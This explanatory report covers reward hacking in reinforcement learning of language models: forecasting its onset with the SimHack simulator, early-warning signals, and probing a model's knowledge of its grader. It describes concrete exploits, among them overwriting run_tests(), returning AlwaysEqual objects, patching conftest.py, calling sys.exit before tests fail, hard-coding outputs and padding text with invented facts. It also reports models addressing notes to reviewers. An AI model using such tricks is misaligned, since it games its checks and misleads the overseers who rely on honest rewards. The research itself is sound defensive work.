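Suppose the starting policy solves a task in 20% of rollouts and hacks it in 0.1%. If training raises Δ_hack by 3 and leaves Δ_correct unchanged, the hack rate for that task rises to about 2%. If training instead raises Δ_hack by 7, the hack rate reaches 52% and the share of correct answers falls to 9.5%, even though Δ_correct is still unchanged.

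A simulated step works as follows:

1. Look up which tasks the target recipe schedules for this step.
2. For each of these tasks, draw the recipe's number of rollouts at random from the three probabilities.
3. Give each drawn rollout its reward, and calculate its advantage within the task's group as GRPO does.
4. Combine the advantages of the correct and hacking rollouts into a signal, and use learned coefficients to work out how it changes both offsets of every task in the pool, including tasks outside this step.
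5. Scale the change by the recipe's learning rate, add it to the offsets and move on to the next step.

At the end of each simulation, the program records the onset, resets all the offsets to zero and starts again. Deng and colleagues ran 100 simulations per recipe, which gives an estimate of the whole distribution of onsets.

The fourth step contains nearly everything that SimHack learns. With 992 tasks there are almost a million ordered pairs of tasks, too many to give each its own coefficient. Instead, each combination of task and outcome, such as a hack on one particular task, has a short list of numbers for the influence it sends and another for how it responds to influence from elsewhere. Multiplying a sender's list by a receiver's gives the effect. The total change to an offset is

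g = A × Δ + b,

where both A and b depend on the rollouts in the batch. The additive part b can move an offset away from zero, while A strengthens or weakens an offset that has already moved. A learned share of each change also carries over into the next step, which imitates the momentum in the optimiser that updates a real model.

A forecast has to account for how rewarding an exploit on one task changes the hack rate on others. Wong and colleagues saw hacking become dominant after 80 to 100 steps in nearly the same environment. At 16 tasks per step, one pass through the pool takes 62 steps, so most tasks have come up only once or twice by step 100. Hacking could hardly take over that early if rewarding an exploit raised the hack rate only on the same task.

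Random draws also let the simulation reproduce the slow early growth of rare exploits. While the hack rate is very low, most simulated batches contain no hacks, so other tasks receive no signal from hacks in those steps.

### Learning the coefficients

For every step of a reference run, Deng and colleagues know how many rollouts on each task were correct, hacks or something else. They put these real counts through the update rule, compare the resulting probabilities with the shares they observed, and adjust the coefficients to minimise

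−Σ (observed share) × ln(predicted probability),

summed over the three outcomes and all tasks, steps and reference runs. After fitting, they keep the coefficients fixed. To forecast a new run, they put in the larger model's starting probabilities and the new recipe's schedule, group size and learning rate. Fitting uses the real batches throughout, but a forecast has to rely on simulated ones, so an early mistake in a forecast can grow.

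The ten reference runs in the main test all trained Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, with the same random task order, 16 rollouts per task and a learning rate of 0.00007. SimHack could not have learned from these runs how more rollouts per task or a lower learning rate affects onset, because neither setting changed. Those effects are built into SimHack, which draws more rollouts, applies the GRPO formula to them, and changes the offsets in proportion to the learning rate.

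If all the reference runs use the same task order, some tasks will always share a batch. When two of these tasks produce hacks in the same steps, the data can't show which one spread the behaviour. Running the same number of reference runs in several different orders would help, and would take no extra compute.

When the starting policy never hacked on a task, SimHack replaces the zero rate with a small positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This floor matters little when some tasks have a measurable hack rate, as in this environment, but it would largely determine the forecast for an exploit that the sample missed on every task. If every task had a floor of one in 10,000, a step of 256 rollouts would have a 2.5% chance of containing a hack. With a floor of one in a million, the chance would be 0.03%. A sample of 1,024 rollouts with no hacks is compatible with both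 floors.

### The test on eight recipes

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs under 33 recipes, which produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and used about 9,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 processors. In 305 of the runs the loophole was run_tests(). The other 20 used the environment that rewards programs for passing the visible example tests. They trained Qwen3-0.6B in 205 runs and Qwen3-4B in 120.

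For the main test, they forecast eight recipes for Qwen3-4B in the run_tests() environment and ran each recipe ten times. They split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five. One group was the true result, and the other was a competing forecast, which shows how well a developer would do by running the target recipe five times. They repeated the split 100 times and averaged the errors.

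The table gives the error in the median onset as a percentage of the true median. The last two columns give the loss for the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has begun hacking. This loss is four times as large for a forecast that is too late as for one that is too early by the same amount.

| Recipe | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | 20th percentile loss, SimHack | 20th percentile loss, five real runs |
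|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Random order 2 (as in the reference runs) | 13.8% | 27.9% | 15.6% | 10.5% |
| Most hackable tasks first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Most hackable tasks last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 14.9% | 27.6% |
| Easiest tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 32 rollouts per task | 19.3% | 40.3% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
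| 64 rollouts per task | 8.5% | 22.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack's median forecast was more accurate than five real runs for six of the eight recipes, although it used no data from Qwen3-4B training runs. It also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation between predicted and true median onset of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the real runs. A perfect ranking has a correlation of 1, and a random one averages 0.

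The recipe with the lower learning rate makes both methods look better than they are, because its zero errors probably come from runs that ended without onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are about 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs. If the recipe also ranked last in every forecast and every group of real runs, leaving it out would lower the rank correlations to about 0.78 and 0.50, respectively. SimHack's zero error is still a real success, because it predicted from runs at a higher learning rate that most runs at the lower one would finish without onset.

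Part of the rival's error comes from the test itself, which compares one noisy median of five runs with another. A forecast equal to the average of all ten runs would lie about halfway between the two groups, so it would miss either group's median by roughly half of the rival's error, or 13.4% with the learning-rate recipe left out. SimHack's error is about the same, at 12.9%. Its median forecasts are therefore about as accurate as this test can detect, and only more real runs per recipe could show how large their true error is. SimHack's advantage over real runs would probably also shrink if a developer ran ten or twenty of them.

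The results for the 20th percentile are weaker. SimHack's average loss is only slightly lower than that of the real runs, and its loss was higher on three of the seven informative recipes. With 32 rollouts per task, its loss was almost four times that of the real runs. Each of its three largest losses, between 14% and 16%, corresponds to a forecast either about 18% to 20% too late or more than 70% too early. Late forecasts are much more likely, given how accurate the medians were. They are also more dangerous, because a developer who planned to stop at the forecast step would let more than one run in five begin hacking. Stopping perhaps a fifth earlier than the simulated 20th percentile would be prudent.

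The test also omits some simple baselines. A developer with ten small runs could forecast their median onset, or fit one growth rate to them and apply it to the larger model's starting hack rate. Without these comparisons, it isn't clear how much of SimHack's accuracy comes from the learned effects between tasks, its most complicated part.

### Rollouts, learning rate and task order

Hacking can begin sooner when each task gets more rollouts. Deng and colleagues attribute this to discovery, since more attempts give a rare exploit more chances to appear and earn a reward. The GRPO formula adds to this effect, because a lone success gets a larger advantage in a larger group.

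However, onset is measured in steps, and with 16 tasks per step, a step with 64 rollouts per task contains four times as many rollouts as a step with 16 per task. If the run with 64 reached onset in half as many steps, the model would still have produced twice as many rollouts by then. A developer who compares group sizes should therefore also compare how much the model has learned by onset.

A lower learning rate delays onset by an amount consistent with the zero errors in the table. The lower rate was 0.00003, three-sevenths of the usual 0.00007. If offsets grow three-sevenths as fast, an onset at step 80 to 100 moves to roughly step 190 to 230. The Qwen3-4B runs in this environment averaged about 193 steps, so many would end before onset. The delay is not necessarily a benefit, because a lower learning rate also slows learning of the intended task.

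Task order had a large effect, and the least intuitive result was that putting easy tasks first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Developers often use this order because learning to solve easy tasks may help a model with hard ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that hacking starts earlier because the hard tasks then come together late in training, when correct answers are scarce and offer little competition to an exploit.

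This result can be reconciled with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems made hacking later and rarer. Wong and colleagues changed which problems were in the pool and mixed easy ones in throughout, so exploits competed with correct answers at every stage. Deng and colleagues kept the pool the same and sorted it, which left the hard tasks without easy ones around them. Both results suggest that an exploit spreads most easily during a stretch of tasks that the model can't solve.

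Task order also complicates comparisons between seeds. Wong and colleagues use the seed to shuffle the training data, so the differences between their ten runs reflect both task order and chance in sampling. Deng and colleagues treat each order as a separate training recipe and run it ten times. Fixing the order in advance removes one source of variation from the forecast and lets a developer choose an order with a late predicted onset of the exploit.

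### Choosing an order by simulation

To test this use of SimHack, Deng and colleagues designed task orders by hand to delay hacking, simulated them, and picked four promising ones. They then trained Qwen3 models with these and with four ordinary orders, which were random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the selected orders than with the ordinary ones. The share of honest correct answers before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, for example 31.4% instead of 30%.

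The researchers did not train with the hand-made designs they rejected, so the delay may be due to good design as much as good selection. Training with two or three of the designs SimHack ranked lowest would have separated the two explanations.

Across the eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79. Most of this may reflect the difference between the two groups. If hacking began later in all four selected orders than in all four ordinary ones, both in the simulation and in reality, but SimHack ranked the orders at random within each group, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.76. The result is therefore good evidence that SimHack can identify an order that delays hacking a lot, but it provides little evidence on whether SimHack can choose between two similar orders.

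### Tasks that spread hacking to others

A few tasks may cause much of the hacking because the model learns a habit on them that it then applies elsewhere. SimHack's coefficients can help find these tasks, since each task has an additive effect that measures how much a rewarded hack on it raises the hack rates of other tasks. Deng and colleagues ranked the tasks by this effect in the environment with visible example tests and read rollouts from the top three.

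- In the top-ranked task, the model had to count the ways to colour a grid. Its program returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other size.
- In the next task, it had to find the fewest steps needed to produce n copies of a letter. The program returned n, or 0 when n was 1.
- In the remaining task, it had to arrange strings to produce the best possible text. The program simply reversed them all.

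Only the grid program contains hard-coded outputs. The other two are shortcuts, and the one that returns n is correct whenever n is prime. The ranking may therefore pick out tasks where a very simple program passes the examples, rather than tasks where the model deliberately tries to cheat. Both kinds of task can teach the model that a short, general-looking answer is enough.

The most common failures don't necessarily spread furthest, as the rise of hard-coded answers in this environment shows, so ranking tasks by influence can add information that a count of exploits lacks. But the influence of the top-ranked tasks is estimated from a fitted model. The real runs that showed a later onset tested new task orders, and Deng and colleagues describe no run with the top-ranked tasks removed. A developer could test the estimate by deleting those tasks, checking in the simulation whether onset moves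 later, and then confirming the result with a few small runs.

Evidence from a different setting also suggests that exploits can spread more easily between tasks than skill does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on half of a set of mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge, and held out the other half. The gap between the reward on training problems and on held-out ones was smaller when the judge gave the reward than when a program checked the final answer. A likely reason is that a trick for persuading the judge works on almost any problem, while learning to solve one problem helps less with the next. If so, removing a few influential tasks may delay hacking without preventing it, since any remaining exploitable task could teach the same trick.

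### What the forecast costs

A Qwen3-4B run takes about 49 GPU-hours and a Qwen3-0.6B run about 13, so the ten Qwen3-0.6B reference runs take about 133. After fitting, each simulation runs on an ordinary processor and uses almost no compute. Running each candidate recipe once on Qwen3-4B would take 98 GPU-hours for two recipes and 147 for three, so the reference runs save compute from the third recipe on. But a single real run gives only one draw from the distribution of onsets. With five runs per recipe, as in the accuracy test, each recipe would take about 245 GPU-hours, and SimHack would use less compute even for one recipe.

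These figures leave out the compute for sampling the starting policy, which Deng and colleagues say is needed only once but don't quantify. The run_tests() environment took about a million rollouts, as many as 20 training runs of 200 steps, and generating them at the speed of a training run would take nearly 1,000 GPU-hours. Sampling alone is much faster because it needs no updates and can use large batches, but even a tenth of that GPU time would push the break-even point from the third candidate to the fifth. A developer who has already measured starting hack rates this way can reuse the samples. For the environment with example tests, Deng and colleagues used only 256 rollouts per task.

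### When small runs mislead

SimHack needs reference runs in which the model hacks. If the small model never finds the exploit, there is no data to fit the coefficients for how hacks spread, so a simulated run without hacks is not evidence that the real run will stay clean. The small model may be too weak to find the exploit. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 4B, the larger of the two models in SimHack's tests, failed to find many of the exploit types in EleutherAI's own set of coding problems.

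A small model can also hack where a larger one doesn't. Among the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on the Countdown game without prior fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat in about 60% of answers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat. Reference runs with the smaller model would have given SimHack plenty of data on how hacking spreads, but it might have forecast an onset in the larger model that never came. SimHack's main safeguard against this error is the larger model's starting hack rate, which is probably close to zero whether or not the model later learns to hack.

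Other comparisons give mixed results on the effect of model size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models of three sizes against the same weak grader and measured how often newly earned credit was undeserved. The share started near 39% at every size and rose by about 25 percentage points, which suggests that a small run can stand in for a large one. Prime Intellect reports that its three-billion-parameter model learned to hack more slowly than its one-billion-parameter model, but with no added instruction, hacking began to rise sharply in the two models only two steps apart.

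Small runs can also mislead a developer who is choosing between training algorithms. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with two other algorithms, DAPO and RLOO, on models that handle both images and text. At two billion parameters, GRPO resisted hacking far better than DAPO, so a developer relying on small runs would have picked GRPO. At eight billion, that advantage was gone. DAPO had the lowest hack rate, at 45.5%, while GRPO stayed between 48% and 53% across sizes. The evidence for SimHack covers only predictions about a larger model trained with the same algorithm, and the two models in its tests come from the same family.

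The forecast also depends on the grader staying the same. When Kenton and colleagues made their judge weaker still, hacking came sooner, so a developer who uses a cheaper, weaker judge for the reference runs would probably predict the onset too early. Repairing a loophole also makes the old reference runs outdated, because the fitted coefficients describe how the previous exploit spread. For the loophole with example tests, Deng and colleagues refitted SimHack on five small runs from that environment.

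Since each task has its own coefficients, SimHack can reorder tasks or leave some out, but it can't forecast a run with new ones. It also needs a detector to label every rollout in the reference runs. If the detector misses an exploit, the rollout counts as "correct" when the gold check misses it too, and as "other" when the gold check catches it. In the second case, the rollout earns a reward that SimHack's three categories don't explain. An exploit that nobody has thought of could therefore become dominant in the real run while the simulation shows no onset.

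Even when the exploits are known, SimHack can't show one replacing another, as happened in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, because it puts them all into one category. It may still predict the total hack rate well. The method allows any number of categories, so a developer could track each exploit separately, but each would need its own detector and enough examples in the reference runs to fit its coefficients.

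A developer can check for some of these problems with little compute before relying on a forecast. Each run of the small model takes about 13 GPU-hours, so the developer can train it with an order or learning rate that the fit didn't use and compare its onset with the simulated one. If the forecast fails there, it is unlikely to work for the larger model. If it succeeds, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about model size, and a few runs of an intermediate-size model would test that.

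## Watching rewards and behaviour in the first steps

A forecast made before training is the same for every seed of a recipe, but the seeds can reach onset many steps apart. Once the run has started, a developer can watch the seed that is running. The training program records the reward of every rollout, and saving the text takes little extra work, so several signals are easy to collect. A signal is more useful if it changes early and rarely changes for harmless reasons.

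### Jumps in the proxy reward

The mean proxy reward per step is the easiest signal to compute. In the run_tests() environment, a model that solves 20% of the problems and always writes code that compiles earns an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1. If exploits replace failed attempts, each percentage point of hack rate adds 0.03 to the mean, so a 5% hack rate raises it by only 0.15.

A rise of that size is easy to miss in a single step. If all 256 rollouts were independent, the standard deviation of the mean reward would be about 0.075. But rollouts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and if the model either always or never solved each task, the standard deviation would be 0.3. Averaging over ten steps cuts the noise to about a third but delays the signal by about five steps. A developer who has already sampled the starting policy can instead subtract that policy's mean reward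 on each task from the rewards for that task in the batch. This also removes jumps caused by the task schedule, such as a stretch of easy tasks.

Most early jumps in reward are harmless. Reward often rises quickly because the model learns the expected answer format. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) isolates this effect by training a small model on school mathematics for 80 steps with a reward for the format alone. The reward nearly reached its maximum, with 97% of answers in the right format, but in the two seeds accuracy improved only 30% and 16% as much as it did with a grader that checked the answers. Real learning also raises the reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained models against lists of grading criteria, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes high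 proxy reward early in training as a sign of genuine quality.

The absence of a jump in reward doesn't rule out an exploit, because a habit such as overwriting the tests can spread through answers that are correct anyway without changing the reward. A more informative signal is the number of successes on tasks that the starting policy never solved. A lone success on such a task gets the largest possible advantage, so it is worth reading whether it is a breakthrough or an exploit.

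### The gap between the proxy and the gold check

If the developer has a gold check, the average difference between the two scores over the N rollouts of a step is

G = (1/N) × the sum over all N rollouts of (proxy score − gold score).

In the run_tests() environment, the gap between the two pass rates is close to the hack rate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the planted preference added 0.5 to an answer's score, so the gap is exactly half the share of answers with the planted feature. In both cases the gap is a measure of the hack rate, so its lead time is the time the hack rate takes to rise from a level a developer can notice to the threshold for onset.

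The table estimates this time for a threshold of half the rollouts, assuming the log-odds of an exploit rise at a constant rate. The fast column uses the log-odds gain of 0.23 per step from Prime Intellect's planted words. The slow column uses 0.043, calculated from the main run of Beigi and colleagues, where the hack rate rose from 25% to 40% in about 16 steps. The last column concerns the variance of the exploit's reward.

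| Hack rate when noticed | Steps left, fast growth | Steps left, slow growth | Variance as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 106 | 4% |
| 5% | 13 | 68 | 19% |
| 10% | 10 | 51 | 36% |
| 25% | 5 | 25 | 75% |

At a hack rate of 1%, a batch of 256 contains two or three exploits, so a developer who runs the gold check on every rollout could notice them early. A language-model judge needs a higher rate. In the coding benchmark of Wong and colleagues, a judge with 235 billion parameters caught 67% of exploits and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers. At that error rate, it would flag about nine honest rollouts per batch, with a standard deviation of about three. The hack rate would have to reach about 5% before the flags in one step rose three standard deviations above that level. The required rate may be higher in practice, because the benchmark's exploits came from models that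 had finished training, and the first exploits of a run may look different.

Using the judge as a penalty makes it less reliable as a warning. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers that the judge flagged, its accuracy on exploits fell by 43% during training in the three seeds they examined. The accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. Among other things, the models had learned to add an explanation after the code, which appeared in 29% of exploits instead of 5%.

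The pass rate can also exceed the model's true accuracy without any new hacking. A grader that gives the wrong verdict at random in 10% of cases would pass 26% of answers from a model that is right 20% of the time. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* found that random errors at this rate did no measurable damage to learning, since they give the model nothing to exploit. This gap shrinks as the model improves, whereas hacking widens it. Earlier training can also leave a gap. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the grader accepted 69.5% of one fine-tuned checkpoint's answers before reinforcement learning began, although only 30.5% were correct. After 20 steps and 320 rollouts, it accepted 99.4%, and 2.2% were correct. The gap at step 0 measures the starting hack rate, and growth from there is the sign of new hacking.

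*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how to separate new errors from old ones when the grader scores answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader credited now but not at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated the share of this new credit, weighted by importance, that all three stronger judges rejected. The comparison of model sizes used the same measure of undeserved credit on medical questions. On scientific questions, the share rose from 63% to 75% with a weak grader but showed no upward trend with a strong one, staying between 19% and 28%. Because the level depends heavily on the grader, a single reading is not very informative.

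The gold score falls far too late to serve as an early warning. With the weak grader, the model's score on an outside medical benchmark kept improving until step 200, well after the training reward had begun to outpace the judges' scores. By step 450, the benchmark score had lost a quarter of its gain. In *Rubric Dropout*, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained against a deliberately weakened checker for 150 steps and scored every rollout with an exact one. The weak checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

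Two signals may help developers who have no gold check. The first comes from the rubric study, in which researchers had the model answer 300 questions with the grading criteria in its prompt, then computed how likely it was to write the same answers without them. The gap in average log-probability per token between the two conditions shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, and the signal rises as the gap shrinks. Within each run, the signal's correlation with the stronger judges' scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. The training reward kept rising until the end, or nearly the end, of every run, even where quality had peaked long before. The signal shows roughly when a model has stopped improving, which helps in choosing a checkpoint but comes too late to forecast onset.

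The second signal comes from the weight updates. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that, on mathematics tasks, the main direction of the updates changed much more in hacking runs than in clean ones. Restricting the updates to directions from a clean run delayed the exploit. This suggests that the change in direction matters for hacking, but using it as a warning would also require knowing how many steps before the exploit begins it appears.

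### Reward variance within groups

GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so the variance of the reward within groups indicates how much signal the update gets. Prime Intellect tracked this variance for the hidden bonus for using the word "silver". In every run where the model hacked the reward, the variance peaked within 0 to 2 steps of takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of the texts contained "silver". It then fell back to zero because nearly every text in a group contained the word.

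That close match in timing follows from arithmetic. The variance x(1 − x) is largest when the hack rate x is one half, which is also where Prime Intellect places takeoff, so the variance peak and takeoff would coincide for any exploit of this kind, whatever caused it to spread. Small differences in timing are also expected, because the variance stays within about 10% of its maximum while x goes from 34% to 66%.

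The peak in variance therefore marks onset but can't forecast it. It also comes late, because a developer can only recognise a peak after the variance has fallen for several steps. The rise before the peak is visible earlier, but it follows from the hack rate and so gives no extra information. At a hack rate of 5%, the variance is only 19% of its maximum.

Prime Intellect could also measure the hidden reward separately because it had planted the exploit. For an unknown exploit, a developer sees only the variance of the total reward, which honest answers also affect. Suppose the model solves each run_tests() problem 20% of the time. The variance then starts at 1.44 and peaks at 2.25 when 30% of rollouts are exploits and half of all rollouts pass. The variance would rise by the same amount if the model instead learned to solve 50% of the problems honestly.

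A fall to zero is just as ambiguous. When the mean reward is high, it can mean that an exploit has taken over or that the model has mastered the tasks. A low mean reward usually means that nothing succeeds. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found that a reward based only on the final outcome gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. In 12 of the 670 runs by Wong and colleagues, the model's answers collapsed into useless or garbled text, mostly after a monitor had penalised nearly everything else.

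### One reward component falls while the total rises

Many rewards add up several scores, and an exploit often raises one while lowering another. For example, in the biography environment of Wong and colleagues, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns points for detail (the number of factual claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports) and quality as rated by a judge. The loophole is that detail counts double. The table gives average scores on test prompts before training and after 200 steps.

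| Score | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with detail doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

When the weight on detail was doubled, the total reward rose from 1.26 to 2.42 even though two of its three main parts got worse. The model had learned to pad its text with invented dates, names and places. Its detail score rose from 0.30, which corresponds to between four and five claims, to 0.96, which corresponds to about 14, so the number of true claims probably changed little while the number of false ones more than tripled.

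This kind of hacking builds up gradually, so Wong and colleagues compare average hack rates at the end of training in this environment instead of counting the runs in which hacking broke out. They count a biography as an exploit if correctness is below 0.20 and detail is above 0.70. Correctness averaged only 0.23 before training, so the rise in detail largely determines when a run's biographies start to count as exploits, and the fall in correctness is a weak signal on its own.

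A developer can compute the signal by logging each reward component separately and flagging any that falls over, say, 20 steps while total reward rises. The Price equation suggests that a component's average should fall if, within groups, the rollouts with the highest total reward tend to score low on that component. A developer could measure this correlation in the first few batches, before the average has moved. It would show whether training is pushing the component up or down, but not when the change would begin.

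Prime Intellect observed a similar pattern, and recommends looking for a hidden source of reward whenever the visible score suddenly drops. However, a component of the reward can also fall without an exploit. A conciseness score usually falls as answers become more complete, and the developer may have chosen the weights knowing that. An exploit that imitates success completely also causes no drop. In the run_tests() environment, for example, the score for compiling stays the same and the score for passing tests goes up.

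### Attempted hacks

In the run_tests() environment, a simple text search can count the rollouts that define a function called run_tests(). In the first version of the environment, these attempts rose alongside successful exploits. In some runs, correct answers that needlessly overwrote run_tests() later became rarer as exploits without a correct answer replaced them, so the model was solving the problem less often.

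There is little evidence that attempts rise before successes when nothing interferes with the run. The overwriting rate includes the exploits, so it always reaches a given threshold before the exploit rate or at the same time, but it may be only slightly earlier. If attempts of all kinds are twice as common as exploits and both grow at the same speed, the overwriting rate reaches the threshold about 3 steps earlier with the fast growth in the first table and 16 steps earlier with the slow growth. Counting all attempts helps more by giving a developer more events to notice while the hack rate is low.

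When the developer discards exploits before the update, the count of exploits in the remaining data stays at zero, so attempts matter on their own. Wong and colleagues filtered this way in one experiment, and some runs hacked anyway. In one of those runs, failed attempts and correct answers with an overwrite came to make up most of the remaining rollouts. A developer who filters this way should track the overwriting rate to see whether the model is overwriting more often.

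Wong and colleagues train on ten seeds but don't report when hacking starts in each one. Their plots average the hack rate over all ten, which can mislead readers about how much warning a single run gives. Ten abrupt rises at different steps would average to a gradual rise that begins when only the earliest seed has started hacking.

When agents take many actions per task, attempts to exploit the reward come before successes within a rollout. *BenchShield* (2026) analysed 456 agent rollouts, of which 314 contained reward hacking. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the rollout, and the median first success came at 76%. A rollout that reached its time or length limit between the two would contain an attempt but no successful exploit. These figures describe the order of events within a rollout and do not show whether attempts become common earlier in training than successes.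 *BenchShield* also found that ordinary logs almost never show whether an attempt affected the reward, which makes attempts easier to count than successes.

Honest behaviour can look like an attempted exploit. For example, models often write tests for their own code, as programmers do. In Wong and colleagues' medical environment, patients suggest a diagnosis, and the grader gives half credit for agreeing with a wrong one. Wong and colleagues label agreement with a correct suggestion as a correct answer with an attempted hack, but an honest doctor would agree too. The rate of such behaviour in the starting policy, or in a run without the loophole, gives a baseline to subtract.

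The text around an exploit can be more distinctive. Wong and colleagues used a language model to look for recurring features in rollouts from within 40 steps of the breakout. In runs without a monitor, 37% of exploits contained remarks about the run_tests() function, for instance that it was optional or only a placeholder, compared with 0.5% of all rollouts in runs without the loophole. Another 42% of exploits included an admission that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient, compared with 7%. Searching for such remarks takes almost no compute, but these figures show only that the remarks accompany exploits. The medical models also became more flattering, with phrases such as "You're absolutely right", although no part of the reward depended on that wording.

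### Features that go with good answers

Wang and colleagues tested a signal that might move before any hacking does. In the first 60 steps of each run, they compared how often the planted feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in poor answers.

An answer counted as good if the judge without the planted preference scored it above 0.5. For example, if 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain a blessing phrase, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, so the odds ratio is 2.25. If the ratio is above 1, training the model to write better answers also makes the feature more common.

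The three runs with the highest ratios (1.09, 1.02 and 0.91) reached onset at steps 116, 68 and 91. A run with a ratio of 0.86 reached it at step 301, and the two with the lowest ratios, 0.57 and 0.53, at steps 460 and 478. The rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83. Six unrelated pairs would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in 17, so the result is promising but could be chance. The comparison also leaves out the two settings where the model never hacked, so it can't show whether the ratio predicts if a run will hack at all.

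The signal would have come about 400 steps ahead in the two slowest runs, where a developer needs warning least, but only 8 to 56 steps ahead in the three fastest. Since hacking had not begun in those 60 steps, a developer might get similar ratios by sampling the starting policy, which would add those steps to the warning. Either way, the developer needs a clean score for each answer and a feature to look for.

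### How late developers notice

Experiments with planted loopholes probably overstate how quickly anyone would notice a real one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases from the training of its commercial models. Anthropic did not detect Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack its rewards until late in training. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a later model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. It had also learned to add many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

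Anthropic resumed that run from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, so at most about three days of training passed between learning and detection. That was quicker than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic still noticed only after the behaviour had spread. Some of the training prompts mentioned a reviewer, and by then the model was also addressing one on tasks where the prompt mentioned none. Anthropic gives no hack rates or step counts, so this delay can't be compared with the lead times in small experiments.

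Detection also depends on people having time to act on the signals. By spring 2026, Anthropic was reviewing all its environments automatically before and during training, but a person had to judge each flag. New environments arrived faster than the system could check them, and loopholes and faults appeared faster than they were repaired. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for loopholes, broken tasks or configuration errors. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

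Correcting rewards automatically avoids this delay. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's grading agent set the reward of confirmed exploits to zero before the program calculated each group's mean and advantages. The correction therefore took effect in the same step, without anyone having to notice a trend, but it works only for exploits the agent recognises.

Testing the finished model is a weak substitute for watching the run. In September 2026, after its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour that severe. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to monitor and reduce as models improve.

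## Questioning the model and reading its activations

Reward curves and rollouts reveal an exploit only once the model has begun to produce it. A model might learn something about its grader earlier, for example that the tests are incomplete or that a certain trick would get past them. Beigi and colleagues looked for such knowledge in coding models and report that it builds up well before hacking becomes frequent and predicts when hacking will start.

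### Three kinds of knowledge about a grader

Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model with about 14 billion parameters, on programming problems from CodeContests. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests run with pytest, a Python testing tool. Three exploits worked. A program could return an AlwaysEqual object, which counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. It could also add a conftest.py file that changes the test results, or call sys.exit to end the test process before a test fails.

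Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME for the ability to reason about such a grader, and split it into three components. The model may judge whether a solution does the intended task, predict whether the tests will accept it, and explain how a wrong solution could pass. They measured each component in three ways:

- They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, during ordinary rollouts.
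- They asked each checkpoint direct questions about a fixed set of tasks and submitted solutions. The model saw the task and the code but no test results.
- They looked for directions in the model's internal activations that separate high-scoring answers to these questions from low-scoring ones.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5 on each component, and 4 or more counted as a yes. Their averaged labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of a sample. The chain of thought was the weaker source, because it omitted about a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked. Beigi and colleagues therefore based their forecasts on the model's answers to direct questions.

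The table gives the step at which each component first passed a rate of 25%.

| Event | Direct questions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges whether the solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Model predicts what the tests accept | 47 | 43 |
| Model explains how a wrong solution could pass | 103 | 96 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 | 164 |

By these scores, the model assesses correctness about 137 steps before it hacks regularly, but the scoring rules reward a clear and well-justified assessment whether or not it is accurate. The judges had no test results and were told to score only what the answer contained, so a detailed argument that an exploit is a correct solution could earn a 4 or a 5.

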